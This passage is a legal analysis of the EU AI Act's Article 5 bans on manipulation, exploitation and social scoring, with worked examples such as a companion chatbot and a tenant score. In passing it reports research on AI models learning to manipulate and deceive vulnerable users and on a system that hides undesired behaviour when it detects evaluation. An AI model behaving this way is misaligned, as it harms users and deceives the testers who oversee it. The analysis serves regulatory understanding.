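The Commission expects providers not to supply a system that is reasonably likely to behave, or be directly used, in a banned way. It also expects them to build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse. These safeguards should be "effective and verifiable", so a policy document alone would probably not be enough. Providers should also exclude banned practices in their terms of use and explain in the instructions what human oversight the system needs. After release, they have to monitor and update the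 system so that it does not come to breach Article 5.

Deployers must not use any AI system for a banned practice, regardless of the terms of their contract with the provider, and the Commission also expects them not to bypass the provider's safeguards. A provider cannot rely on the contract alone if it could have prevented a foreseeable misuse by technical means.

The same division applies to general-purpose systems. Article 5 does not mention these systems, but it covers any "AI system", which includes them. The Future of Privacy Forum therefore seems to go too far in describing this as an extension of the article. The Commission did add the expectation of safeguards, which the eight original bans do not mention. It infers that providers are responsible because seven of those bans cover supplying a system as well as using it. A provider could challenge that inference in court, but this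 would be harder under the two bans of 2026, where lawmakers wrote safeguards into the law.

The Future of Privacy Forum argues more persuasively that, because Article 5 bans practices, it could also apply to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, or to kinds of system that do not exist yet. But the guidelines deal with general-purpose systems, such as a finished chatbot, not the underlying models developers build them on.

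There is some doubt about whether the bans bind anyone besides providers and deployers. The Commission discusses only these two groups, although the Act also recognises importers and distributors. Lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright point out in Data Protection Report's *Prohibited practices under the AI Act* (2025) that Article 5 doesn't use the terms "provider" or "deployer". They argue, as excerpted in PYMNTS's *Prohibited practices under the AI Act*, that the ban on placing a system on the market binds any entity that does so, whether or not it is a provider, and the wording supports them. In practice the difference may be small, because whoever first supplies a system in the EU is usually its provider or an importer acting for a foreign provider.

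### Example: a general-purpose system that can infer emotions

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that processes speech and video. Customers use it to transcribe meetings, summarise calls and translate, but it can also tell whether a speaker sounds angry. The company does not know which customers will use that function, or on whom. Its terms and instructions prohibit using the function on workers or students, except for medical or safety reasons, as the European Commission expects.

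One customer, a call centre, uses the function to detect angry callers. According to Conventus Law, the guidelines allow this under Article 5, provided that the system does not also track employees' emotions. The call centre therefore has to make sure that the software analyses only the caller's voice.

A second call centre breaches Article 5 by switching the function on for its own staff to see who loses patience with customers. Calling the project a well-being programme would not exempt it, because monitoring general well-being is not a medical reason.

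If someone reports the second call centre to the provider, or the provider discovers the misuse during checks on a platform it runs, the Commission expects it to take "appropriate measures". The guidelines do not specify any for this case, but blocking the function for that customer would be an obvious option. The Commission expects less monitoring if the customer runs a downloaded copy on its own servers, where the provider has little information. Even on its own platform, the provider should not monitor everything its customers do.

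The guidelines do not settle whether the ban on emotion recognition covers a provider that learns of the misuse and does nothing. The ban applies to a provider that places a system on the market, or puts it into service "for this specific purpose", and this provider supplied a general tool whose terms excluded that purpose. An authority might argue that continuing to serve the customer amounts to supplying the system for the banned use. The provider would reply that it placed the system on the market long before, for lawful uses.

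The case is simpler if the provider's sales material recommends the function to managers who want to measure staff morale. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends partly on its advertising, so the provider would be supplying the system for a banned purpose, and a contrary clause in the contract would be unlikely to protect it.

### Disputed points of scope

The Future of Privacy Forum sees a contradiction in how the guidelines treat systems that an organisation builds for itself. The Commission includes in-house development in "putting into service", which the bans cover, but the Act exempts research and development before a system enters service. The contradiction may result from one word. The think tank quotes the guidelines as covering "in-house development or deployment", which would include development alone. The February text has "and" instead of "or", and the Commission's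 example is a public authority that both builds and deploys a scoring tool. On that reading there is no contradiction, because the ban applies only once the authority starts to use the tool.

The relationship with data protection law is harder. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, but allows them in some cases, such as with explicit consent. The Future of Privacy Forum asks which law prevails if a decision meets one of those exceptions but is a prohibited practice under the AI Act. Both laws probably apply, which would make the practice unlawful, because an exception in the GDPR lifts only the GDPR's own restriction. A company might still argue that the GDPR's permission applies, since the AI Act "shall not affect" the GDPR. The guidelines address only the reverse case, in which Article 5 allows something that another law forbids.

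The Commission generally responds to uncertainty by promising to review the guidelines regularly as it gains experience with the bans and as technology and markets change. According to BioDiritto, enforcement decisions and Court of Justice rulings may also lead to updates.

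## Subliminal, manipulative and exploitative techniques

The first two bans in Article 5, on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, depend on how a system affects people's decisions and how much harm is likely to follow, so an authority can rarely decide a case by examining the software alone.

### The four conditions in point (a)

The European Commission breaks point (a) down into four conditions:

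1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. This means that it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
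4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban also requires a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour, and from the behaviour to the harm. If a chatbot lies to a user about a medicine, and the user then loses money on shares they had already decided to buy, the ban does not apply because the lie did not cause the loss.

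The Commission, following consumer law, considers the third condition met if a system is capable of causing a distorted decision, even if nobody has made one yet. The Act is less clear. It applies "reasonably likely" only to the harm, so a provider could argue that someone must actually have made the decision. But the ban also covers systems that merely have the objective of distorting behaviour, and it applies as soon as a system reaches the market, which supports the Commission's reading.

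### What point (b) changes

Point (b) applies to systems that exploit a vulnerability people have because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation, whatever technique the system uses. The system must still materially distort their behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An authority does not have to show that the system appreciably impaired their ability to make an informed decision. The Commission explains that these people's vulnerabilities already reduce that ability.

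Age covers children under 18 and older people. One of the Commission's examples is a toy that offers children digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. The third category includes people in extreme poverty, members of ethnic or religious minorities, and potentially people in temporary situations such as unemployment or heavy debt. An algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans could therefore breach point (b). Targeting people by their phone model or the size of their city would not, even though both may be related to income.

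The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities does not cover loneliness, because anyone can be lonely. A system that exploits a lonely adult can still breach point (a), but the authority then has to prove that the system used a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique and impaired the person's decision.

A system doesn't exploit people merely because it serves them badly. The Commission says that the ban doesn't cover an app just because people with disabilities cannot use it, and that accidental bias against poorer people is not automatically exploitation. It takes a stricter view of a provider that knows its system unlawfully discriminates against poorer people and is likely to cause significant harm, but doesn't correct the problem.

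When both bans could apply, the Commission looks at the dominant aspect of the practice. Point (a) takes precedence if the technique would work regardless of the person's vulnerability, and point (b) does if the system targets one of the protected groups. The maximum fine is the same for both, so the choice mainly affects what an authority has to prove.

### The three techniques

The Act does not define any of the three techniques in point (a), so the definitions below are the Commission's.

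| Technique | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal | Influences people without their being aware of the influence, how it works or its effects | An image that flashes by too quickly to notice |
| Purposefully manipulative | By design or objective aim, influences behaviour in a way that undermines autonomy and free choice | Background sound that makes users anxious |
| Deceptive | Presents false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people | A chatbot that imitates a relative's voice |

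The Commission uses "subliminal" more broadly than the traditional academic definition, under which the person remains unaware of the stimulus itself. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes that definition and recommends a broader one, because the narrow one might miss techniques that raise ethical concerns. The Commission's examples include hidden images and masked sounds, which meet the narrow definition, but also misdirection and altering a user's sense of time. With the last two, people may see everything on the screen and still not realise how it affects them.

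One drawback of this approach is that it covers a lot of ordinary software. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that many AI systems may already count as covert because people don't understand how they work. Few users know, for example, why a video platform recommended a particular clip. If that is enough to make a technique subliminal, the ban is limited mainly by its conditions on distortion and harm.

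Manipulative and deceptive techniques do not have to be hidden. Recital 29 of the Act also covers people who notice an attempt to influence them but cannot resist it. A chatbot that makes a user feel guilty for logging off is an example, since the user can read everything it writes.

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They treat these as possible parts of a definition, because philosophers do not agree on one. Point (a) relies on some of the four more than others.

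| Axis | What Carroll and colleagues mean by it | Its role in point (a) |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Changing people's behaviour or beliefs raises the system's reward in training | Not a condition, but possible evidence of an objective |
| Intent | The system reasons or plans about how its behaviour serves some goal | Not a condition, because an effect on behaviour is enough |
| Covertness | People are unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Necessary only for subliminal techniques |
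| Harm | Harm to the person, for instance being worse off than without the system's action | Necessary, and it must be significant |

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) draw a different distinction, between "process harm" and "outcome harm". On their account, manipulation always causes process harm, because it tries to bypass a person's reasoning, but it causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the result is bad for that person. Article 5 bans manipulation only if it leads, or is likely to lead, to a harmful outcome. The researchers argue that tests before release should measure both kinds of harm, because developers can observe a model's behaviour at that stage more reliably than its later effects on users.

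### Manipulation that nobody intended

Point (a) does not require intent, so the Commission applies it even to a system that learned manipulative techniques in training. It cites Carroll and colleagues on how this happens. A language model can imitate manipulation found in its training data. A system trained on human feedback can also learn that manipulation earns approval, clicks or viewing time.

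In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to win positive feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else. An authority that tested a system like this on a few ordinary users might well miss the manipulation.

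The word "purposefully" is hard to apply to manipulation that the provider did not intend. The Commission looks for the purpose in the technique, which must "objectively aim" to influence people, rather than in the provider's mind. It excludes manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", so long as the provider took suitable precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. Its guidelines do not explain "incidental". Carroll and colleagues offer a workable test by distinguishing behaviour that occurs by chance from a systematic pattern that serves a goal. If a chatbot once flatters a user into renewing a subscription, it may have done so by chance, but chance is an unlikely explanation if it flatters users whenever they hesitate to renew. A provider could still object that "purposefully" ordinarily implies a person with a purpose, and could cite the Commission's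 own advice to interpret the bans narrowly.

Generative AI systems sometimes "hallucinate", or make false statements that nobody intended. The Commission says that this may not count as a deceptive technique, particularly if the provider has told users about the system's limits and built in safeguards. It adds that the system should not be intended for, or used in, sensitive areas such as health, education or elections, where errors are likely to have serious consequences. The provider of a medical chatbot that invents dosages would therefore have a weaker defence.

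The Commission's third case is a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, stops its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. In its guidelines, the Commission calls this deceptive and says it "may be prohibited" if significant harm is reasonably likely. The reasoning is not obvious, because the people deceived are the testers, while the victims are probably users. One way to meet the conditions is to treat the testers' approval of the system as the distorted decision. Point (a) covers harm to "another person", so the testers themselves would not need to be harmed. But deceiving testers is not a breach if the hidden behaviour is harmless.

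### Material distortion and lawful persuasion

The Commission interprets "material distortion" using the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, from which lawmakers borrowed the test of whether a decision was impaired. Under the directive, even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision.

Consumer law judges a practice by its likely effect on an average consumer, someone reasonably well informed, observant and careful. An authority does not have to show that the practice misled a given percentage of people. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's decisions.

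For AI systems that affect a group, the Commission applies the same approach to the average member of that group. It also allows authorities to consider the effect on a specific individual when an average is hard to use. This makes sense for a system that tailors its messages to each user, since a message that works on one user may not work on anyone else.

Point (a) does not cover lawful persuasion. The Commission describes persuasion as transparent, based on relevant and accurate information, and leaving people able to evaluate what they are told. It can appeal to emotions as well as reason. For example, a seller that openly personalises its recommendations is using persuasion, but one that secretly uses emotion recognition to time a higher price for when a customer is most likely to accept it is using manipulation.

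Consent can help take a practice outside the ban. The Commission allows subliminal techniques in a language-learning app if the app is open about them and users freely agree. Medical treatment can also use such techniques if it follows the applicable law and medical standards, which include explicit consent.

Some of the Commission's other criteria are less convincing. It says persuasion aligns the interests of both parties, while manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Much ordinary advertising benefits only the seller, yet the Act's preamble does not treat it as manipulation in itself. The Commission also treats compliance with data protection and consumer law as a sign that a practice is lawful persuasion. Compliance is useful evidence, but those laws were not written to assess whether a chatbot impairs someone's judgement.

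### How serious the harm has to be

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The factors that the Commission says make it more significant include its severity, duration and irreversibility, and the number and vulnerability of the people affected. Bruises and temporary discomfort are normally too minor to count as significant, though the threshold may be lower for children. Psychological harm can build up gradually, and the Commission accepts that it is harder to measure.

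The Commission takes the scale of the harm into account, but it also says that the effects on individuals should always be material and significant. A system that costs ten million people two euros each would therefore probably fall outside point (a). Akbulut and colleagues study smaller harms, partly because low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society.

If harm has not yet occurred, the main issue is whether the provider or deployer could reasonably foresee it and what they have done to prevent it. The Commission recommends user controls, good industry practice and clear information about the system. Harm from an outside cause would not count against the company. The Commission's example is a user who becomes depressed because of events in their private life.

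### What the persuasion experiments found

Language models can change people's minds when people agree to talk to them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models. In the first, a conversation with a model raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 14 for a campaign video. The video lasted a minute at most, so the chatbots also had more time to persuade people.

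Skilled people are also less persuasive than the models. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with elite debaters who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more. Its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed. This suggests that the AI's advantage came mainly from supplying more information, faster. If the information is accurate, this is close to what the Commission describes as lawful persuasion.

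The information AI models use to persuade people isn't always accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) covered 76,977 participants and 19 models, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy. A provider that trained a model this way and saw its accuracy fall would find it hard to describe the resulting falsehoods as incidental hallucinations.

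All of these participants had conversations designed to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. The researchers gave 3,160 people a general-purpose assistant and, for one group, secretly instructed it to argue against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. One reason is that 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics.

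The covert assistant had little effect, although it is much closer to the techniques described in point (a). The open conversation, which looks more like lawful persuasion, had a large effect. The result may not carry over to companion apps, where users return to the same personal subjects every day and the system does not have to wait for an opportunity to influence them.

Akbulut and colleagues studied more directly how manipulative techniques affect people. In nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, they gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as steering participants towards a particular investment fund. In one version they also told it to use manipulative tactics. In the public policy studies, 30.3% of its replies in that version contained such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal. But the two versions often changed beliefs and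 behaviour by similar amounts, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change. An authority therefore cannot conclude that a system distorted someone's decision just because it used a manipulative technique.

The evidence on choices involving real money is mixed. Hackenburg and Wagner's team found that AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 572 participants decided how to divide a possible £97 prize between themselves and a charity. They found the AI's advice more convincing than human advice, but neither significantly changed how much they gave. The researchers had asked this AI only to advise, not to raise money, which may explain the difference.

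Shoppers are poor at noticing commercial influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a study with 2,012 participants, chatbots steered people towards sponsored products, and only 22.3% of those who talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade reported any bias. The researchers suspect that a "Sponsored" label let people know a product was sponsored, but not that the chatbot was arguing for it. This is a problem for the Commission's reliance on disclosure as a safeguard. General warnings may work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a protective effect in experiments where some participants saw a warning before talking to a persuasive model.

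These experiments are most useful for the third condition, because they show that language models can change decisions, though not that the changed decisions were badly informed. A good argument that changes a participant's mind does not distort their decision. The experiments provide almost no evidence about the fourth condition, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues note that causing real harm to participants would be unethical, so authorities will need other evidence, such as chat logs, complaints and medical records.

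### A companion chatbot that keeps a distressed user talking

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support, and many earn more when users stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six of them respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, chatted briefly and then said it was leaving. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used it, so companion apps can evidently work without it.

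The researchers then had 1,161 people talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When the chatbot said it had "one more thing" to say, they stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity helped explain the difference, but enjoyment did not.

Suppose that a recently widowed man talks to such an app every night. He tells it that he cannot sleep and sometimes thinks of hurting himself. Whenever he says goodnight, the chatbot replies that it needs him and begs him to stay, and he often stays until morning. Over several months he stops seeing friends, loses his job and seriously harms himself. The provider had trained the chatbot to prolong conversations and had ignored complaints about similar cases.

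The first condition is met because the provider placed the app on the market. The chatbot's pleas are probably purposefully manipulative, since they take advantage of the man's grief and serve the objective of longer conversations that the system was trained for. They are not subliminal, because he can read them. The argument for deception is weaker because, although the chatbot's claim to need him is misleading, he knows he is talking to software.

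On the third condition, the provider would say that the man stayed because he liked the chatbot's company. An authority could compare the nights when the chatbot pleaded and the nights when it did not. The experiment by De Freitas and colleagues would help a little, because it shows that people stay without enjoying themselves, but it measured seconds after one conversation, not months of lost sleep. The authority could also consider this man individually rather than rely on an average user.

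Self-harm is clearly a significant harm, so the harder part of the fourth condition is causation. Bereavement alone might explain his decline. But he had told the chatbot about his state of mind, and the complaints had warned the provider of the danger, so the provider could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. An authority would have a strong case under point (a). The Commission gives a similar example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour.

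Point (b) probably wouldn't apply, because loneliness is excluded and grief is similar. It might apply if he had a long-term mental illness that counted as a disability and the chatbot exploited it. If the user were a 15-year-old, the authority could rely on age and would not have to prove that his ability to make an informed decision was impaired.

If the only consequence is an occasional late night, the chatbot still manipulates him, but the ban does not apply because the harm is not significant. Most of the manipulative goodbyes in the app study may well fall outside the ban for the same reason. Proposals for a separate ban on addictive design would address this gap.

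The ban does not apply to a companion chatbot that is warm and engaging but says goodnight when its user does. The user might still become attached to it and sleep badly, but the chatbot would not have used a banned technique. The Commission accepts companion chatbots that use a human-like manner to keep people engaged, provided they do not use other manipulative practices that are likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

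The case is harder if the provider trained the chatbot to end late conversations, directed distressed users to a crisis line and tested both measures thoroughly. If the chatbot still made a single plea, the Commission would probably regard it as incidental. That would protect the provider, but the exemption comes from the guidelines, and a court might not apply it if the harm was grave.

### A scam with a cloned voice

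A scam fits point (a) more easily. Suppose a caller uses AI to imitate a woman's voice, tells her father that she is in police custody and persuades him to transfer €20,000. The technique is deceptive, the father would not have paid had he known who was calling, and the loss is large and immediate. If the caller chose him because age had reduced his ability to recognise scams, point (b) may apply instead.

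AI has reduced the work needed to deceive people with personalised messages. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 101 people. Messages written entirely by AI got 54% of recipients to click a link, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. Human experts also reached 54%, but the AI could research each target and write a personal message with far less labour. The study measured clicks, so it does not show how many people would have lost money.

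A caller who uses a cloned voice to scam someone is already committing fraud, but is hard to find. Article 5(1)(a) may be more useful against a company that sells a voice-cloning tool for impersonating people. A general voice tool with effective safeguards against impersonation would probably fall outside the ban. If the caller used the same deception to ask for only €20, the harm would probably be too small for Article 5, leaving the matter to criminal law.

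## Social scoring

The ban on social scoring, in Article 5(1)(c), covers some of the ways people use AI scores, not scoring in general. Unlike the two bans on manipulation and exploitation, it does not require significant harm. A practice breaches the ban if it meets three conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics.
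3. The resulting score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment that is either in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or unjustified or disproportionate to the people's social behaviour or its gravity.

Either alternative satisfies the third condition. For example, a lender can breach the ban by using data from an unrelated part of someone's life, even if the consequence is mild, and a city can breach it with relevant data if the penalty is excessive. The ban binds private companies as well as public authorities because lawmakers extended it to them during the negotiations.

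### Almost any AI score about a person can qualify

The second condition excludes very little. According to the European Commission, a score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Social behaviour includes paying debts, volunteering and obeying traffic rules, and personal characteristics include income, health, address and type of car. Genicot (2025), in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, finds it hard to imagine an AI score about an individual that would not fit this definition. Genicot presumes that lawmakers were thinking of systems that judge people's morality or trustworthiness, but the final wording also fits an ordinary credit score.

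The phrase "over a certain period of time" narrows the definition slightly. The Commission takes it to mean that the data must span a period, so a one-off rating from a single situation normally falls outside the ban. As an example that meets the condition, the Commission describes a system that uses cameras and motion sensors in a refugee camp to assess which migrants might abscond.

In the EU AI Act, the phrase "over a certain period of time" describes the evaluation and not the data, so a company that calculated one score from five years of records could argue that it evaluated the person only once. The Commission would probably reject that argument, since it warns against circumventing the condition.

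Because the definition is so broad, whether a score is legal depends mostly on how it is used. A score that a bank can lawfully use can be unlawful for an employer to use.

### "Leading to" and the SCHUFA judgment

The ban applies only if the score causes unfavourable or detrimental treatment. Unfavourable treatment means being treated worse than others, such as being picked for an extra fraud inspection, while detrimental treatment involves harm. The European Commission also applies the ban to systems that could lead to such treatment but have not yet done so.

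Often one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's main consumer credit agency, sells scores to banks but doesn't lend money. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It disclosed her score, 85.96%, and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a business secret. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions, and the dispute raised the question of whether SCHUFA had made one about her.

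In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender relies strongly on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The Commission applies the same reasoning to social scoring, so a company that only supplies the score can still fall under the ban. The score does not have to be the sole cause of the treatment, but it must play "a sufficiently important role". Genicot also supports applying the judgment to social scoring, but with a slightly stricter test under which the score should be decisive. Genicot had shared a draft of the article with the officials writing the guidelines and reports that they reproduced some of its statements, so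 the two views are not independent. The Court has interpreted only the GDPR on this point and could still read "leading to" in the AI Act differently.

### When two contexts are unrelated

The European Commission looks for data with "no apparent connection" to the purpose of the evaluation. It also considers whether people could reasonably expect the data to be used this way. The Future of Privacy Forum compares this to the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, which forbids reusing personal data in ways incompatible with the purpose it was collected for.

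Machine learning makes this test difficult to apply because it can find connections that are not obvious. Some lenders, for example, use the time of day when a person applies online, or the contacts in their phone. If a lender could show that such data is related to credit just by showing that it predicts who repays, almost nothing would be unrelated, because developers generally keep data that improves a prediction. It makes more sense to ask whether society treats the two contexts as separate.

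The Commission's examples mostly support that reading. It objects to using people's internet connections to choose which tax returns to inspect, and doesn't consider whether those connections predict tax evasion. But it allows companies to detect financial fraud with data that is "objectively relevant" to the risk, and a company could try to prove relevance with statistics.

A score can also be reused outside the context it was calculated for. In the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, landlords, employers and car insurers have used credit scores originally meant for lenders. Genicot argues that such reuse in the EU could breach the ban, whatever the score's maker intended. AI agents may add to the problem because they handle data from their users' work and private lives. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that the Act does not adequately protect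 the boundaries between those contexts.

### When treatment is unjustified or disproportionate

Under the other alternative, an authority compares the severity of the treatment with the gravity of the behaviour and asks whether the treatment has a legitimate aim. In one of the European Commission's examples, an agency scores families to find children at risk, then removes children whose parents have only missed some doctor's appointments or received traffic fines. Protecting children is a legitimate aim, but the response is far too severe.

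The word "gravity" fits a system that punishes misconduct, such as a driving licence that loses points for each offence, better than one that makes predictions. Genicot points out that developers would say their scores are based on patterns that predict an outcome and do not punish anyone. If a bank refuses a loan because the applicant's friends repaid theirs late, the applicant has done nothing whose gravity an authority could measure.

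This alternative also mentions only social behaviour, although a score can rest entirely on personal characteristics such as age. One could argue that it does not apply to those scores, or that bad treatment is always unjustified if the person's behaviour gave no reason for it. The second argument would threaten ordinary insurance pricing by age. An authority would probably take a middle course and ask whether the characteristic was a fair basis for the decision.

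The Commission expects providers and deployers to show that their scoring is legitimate, including by disclosing the types and sources of their data. This is hard to reconcile with the general rule that an authority must prove every condition of a ban. Article 5(1)(c) does not reverse the burden of proof, and non-binding guidelines cannot do so alone. A company that refused to explain its system would still take a considerable risk.

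### How the ban compares with China's system

The popular image of China's social credit system has strongly influenced the idea of scores as rewards and punishments. In that image, the government gives every citizen a single score that determines what they may do. Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, said in 2023 that China used social scoring "to control individuals", and presented the EU's ban as a response.

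*Social Credit System in China* (Kuo, 2024) finds various systems at different levels of government and in different sectors. Genicot notes that the project China announced in 2014 is far from fully implemented. No single national score covers all citizens, and much of the system concerns whether companies comply with regulations. One of the harshest measures for individuals is a court blacklist of people who evade judgments against them. People on the list cannot fly or stay in expensive hotels.

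Some local projects come closer to the popular image of social scoring. Under a plan by the city of Changsha, residents would gain points for giving blood or volunteering with the Communist Youth League and lose points for traffic violations.

Article 5(1)(c) of the EU AI Act might not cover much of the blacklisting and scoring that courts and cities do. A court can keep a blacklist without AI, and a city can add and subtract points by fixed rules that may not amount to an AI system. The ban fits the popular image of social scoring better than it fits these practices. The European Commission gives the example of a city that uses AI to rate its residents' trustworthiness and withdraws benefits for minor misconduct, such as returning library books late.

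### The Commission's examples on both sides of the line

Several of the European Commission's other examples resemble systems that European governments have used. In one, a tax authority categorises people suspected of child benefit fraud by criteria such as low income and dual nationality, then stops their payments and demands money back. This example closely follows the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Another resembles a Polish system for profiling unemployed people, which Poland abandoned after it was found unconstitutional.

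| Setting | What the Commission considers banned | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Tax inspections | Selecting people by social habits or internet connections | Using relevant data, such as income and assets |
| Welfare fraud | Scoring claimants by a spouse's nationality, social media behaviour or performance at work | Using lawfully collected data that is relevant to the benefit |
| Support for jobseekers | Scoring people by marital status, chronic illness or addiction | Using age and education |
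| Insurance | Setting life insurance premiums from unrelated bank data | Raising car insurance premiums in proportion to risky driving |
| Credit | Deciding on a housing loan from unrelated personal characteristics | Using income, expenses and other financial circumstances |
| Online shopping | Exploitative and unfair price differences | Faster refunds for regular customers who return few products |

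The Commission repeatedly adds that the practices it accepts must comply with other EU and national law. This advice is useful when another law specifies which data are relevant. When no such law exists, the advice is partly circular, because the ban itself may determine whether the scoring is lawful.

Data from the same source can also have both prohibited and permitted uses. The refugee camp system described above may be banned, but the Commission accepts using data on people's compliance in a camp for decisions about resettlement or employment, if the procedures in migration law keep the treatment justified and proportionate. This is one of the Commission's less convincing examples, because it does not explain why behaviour in a camp is relevant to someone's employment.

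### Credit, welfare, driving and platform scores

*Credit scoring* is the clearest case because the EU's Consumer Credit Directive already sets out what lenders may consider. They must assess borrowers using relevant information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and may not obtain information from social networks. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) likewise distinguishes credit scoring based on financial flows from social scoring based on data from many contexts, but notes that some credit systems analyse social networks. A lender using such a system would risk breaching both the directive and the ban on social scoring.

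Arnal (2025) warns in *Unfit for purpose?* that lenders face overlapping and sometimes conflicting requirements under the Act's high-risk duties and the GDPR as interpreted in SCHUFA.

*Welfare-fraud scores* are harder to classify. Checking that benefits go to the right people is a legitimate aim, but being singled out for inspection already counts as unfavourable treatment. Much therefore depends on whether the data are relevant to the decision, which can vary even within one agency. An agency needs to know a claimant's income to decide whether they are eligible for a means-tested benefit, but that does not make low income evidence of fraud.

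In *telematics insurance*, a device in the car records how someone drives. The insurer uses this data to price the risk of an accident, so the contexts match. A small premium increase for repeated speeding is probably proportionate, but doubling the premium after one hard stop might not be. If the insurer sold the driving score to an employer hiring office staff, the contexts would no longer match, and the employer could breach the ban by rejecting someone because of the score.

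*Platform ratings* usually fall outside the ban. A driver's average star rating aggregates passengers' opinions and does not necessarily involve AI. This changes if the platform uses AI to combine ratings with other information, such as cancelled trips, and gives the best jobs to the highest-scoring drivers. Calling this a reward would not necessarily avoid the ban, because the European Commission says that rewards for some people can count as unfavourable treatment of others. Because the data come from the same work that the score affects, an authority would mainly examine whether the treatment was proportionate. Giving a driver slightly fewer good jobs would be easier to defend than removing them from the platform after one bad week.

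### A tenant score, field by field

Suppose a letting company buys scores from a tenant-screening firm. The firm has trained an AI system on past tenancies, and the system uses three years of data about each applicant. Everyone starts with 50 points, and the letting company automatically rejects anyone who scores below 60. The system gives one applicant, Ana, the following points.

| Data field | Source | Ana's points | Related to renting? |
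|---|---|---|---|
| Income compared with the rent | Payslips | +14 | Yes |
| Rent paid on time | Previous landlords | +12 | Yes |
| Damage to a previous flat | Previous landlord | −4 | Yes |
| Consumer credit score | Credit agency | −4 | Disputed |
| Late-night food deliveries | Data broker | −14 | No |

Ana scores 54, and the letting company rejects her. Without the food delivery data, she would have scored 68 and passed.

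The screening firm supplied an AI system that evaluates Ana's behaviour and characteristics over three years, and the letting company used it. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score leads to her rejection even though another company calculated it. The food delivery data come from a context with no apparent connection to renting. A statistical link between late-night orders and noisy tenants, which the firm may cite in reply, does not make the two contexts related. Both companies would probably be in breach.

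Ana might not know that the field exists. In a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that people subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about how the company produced their score, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. She could use that right to find out why she failed.

The credit score is harder to classify. It was made for lenders, and Genicot would treat its reuse by a landlord as potentially unlawful. But paying rent and repaying a loan both depend on paying on time, so the letting company has a reasonable argument that the contexts are related. Removing the credit score alone would not change Ana's result, because it would raise her only to 58. An applicant whom it pushed below 60 would have a better case for testing whether the contexts are related.

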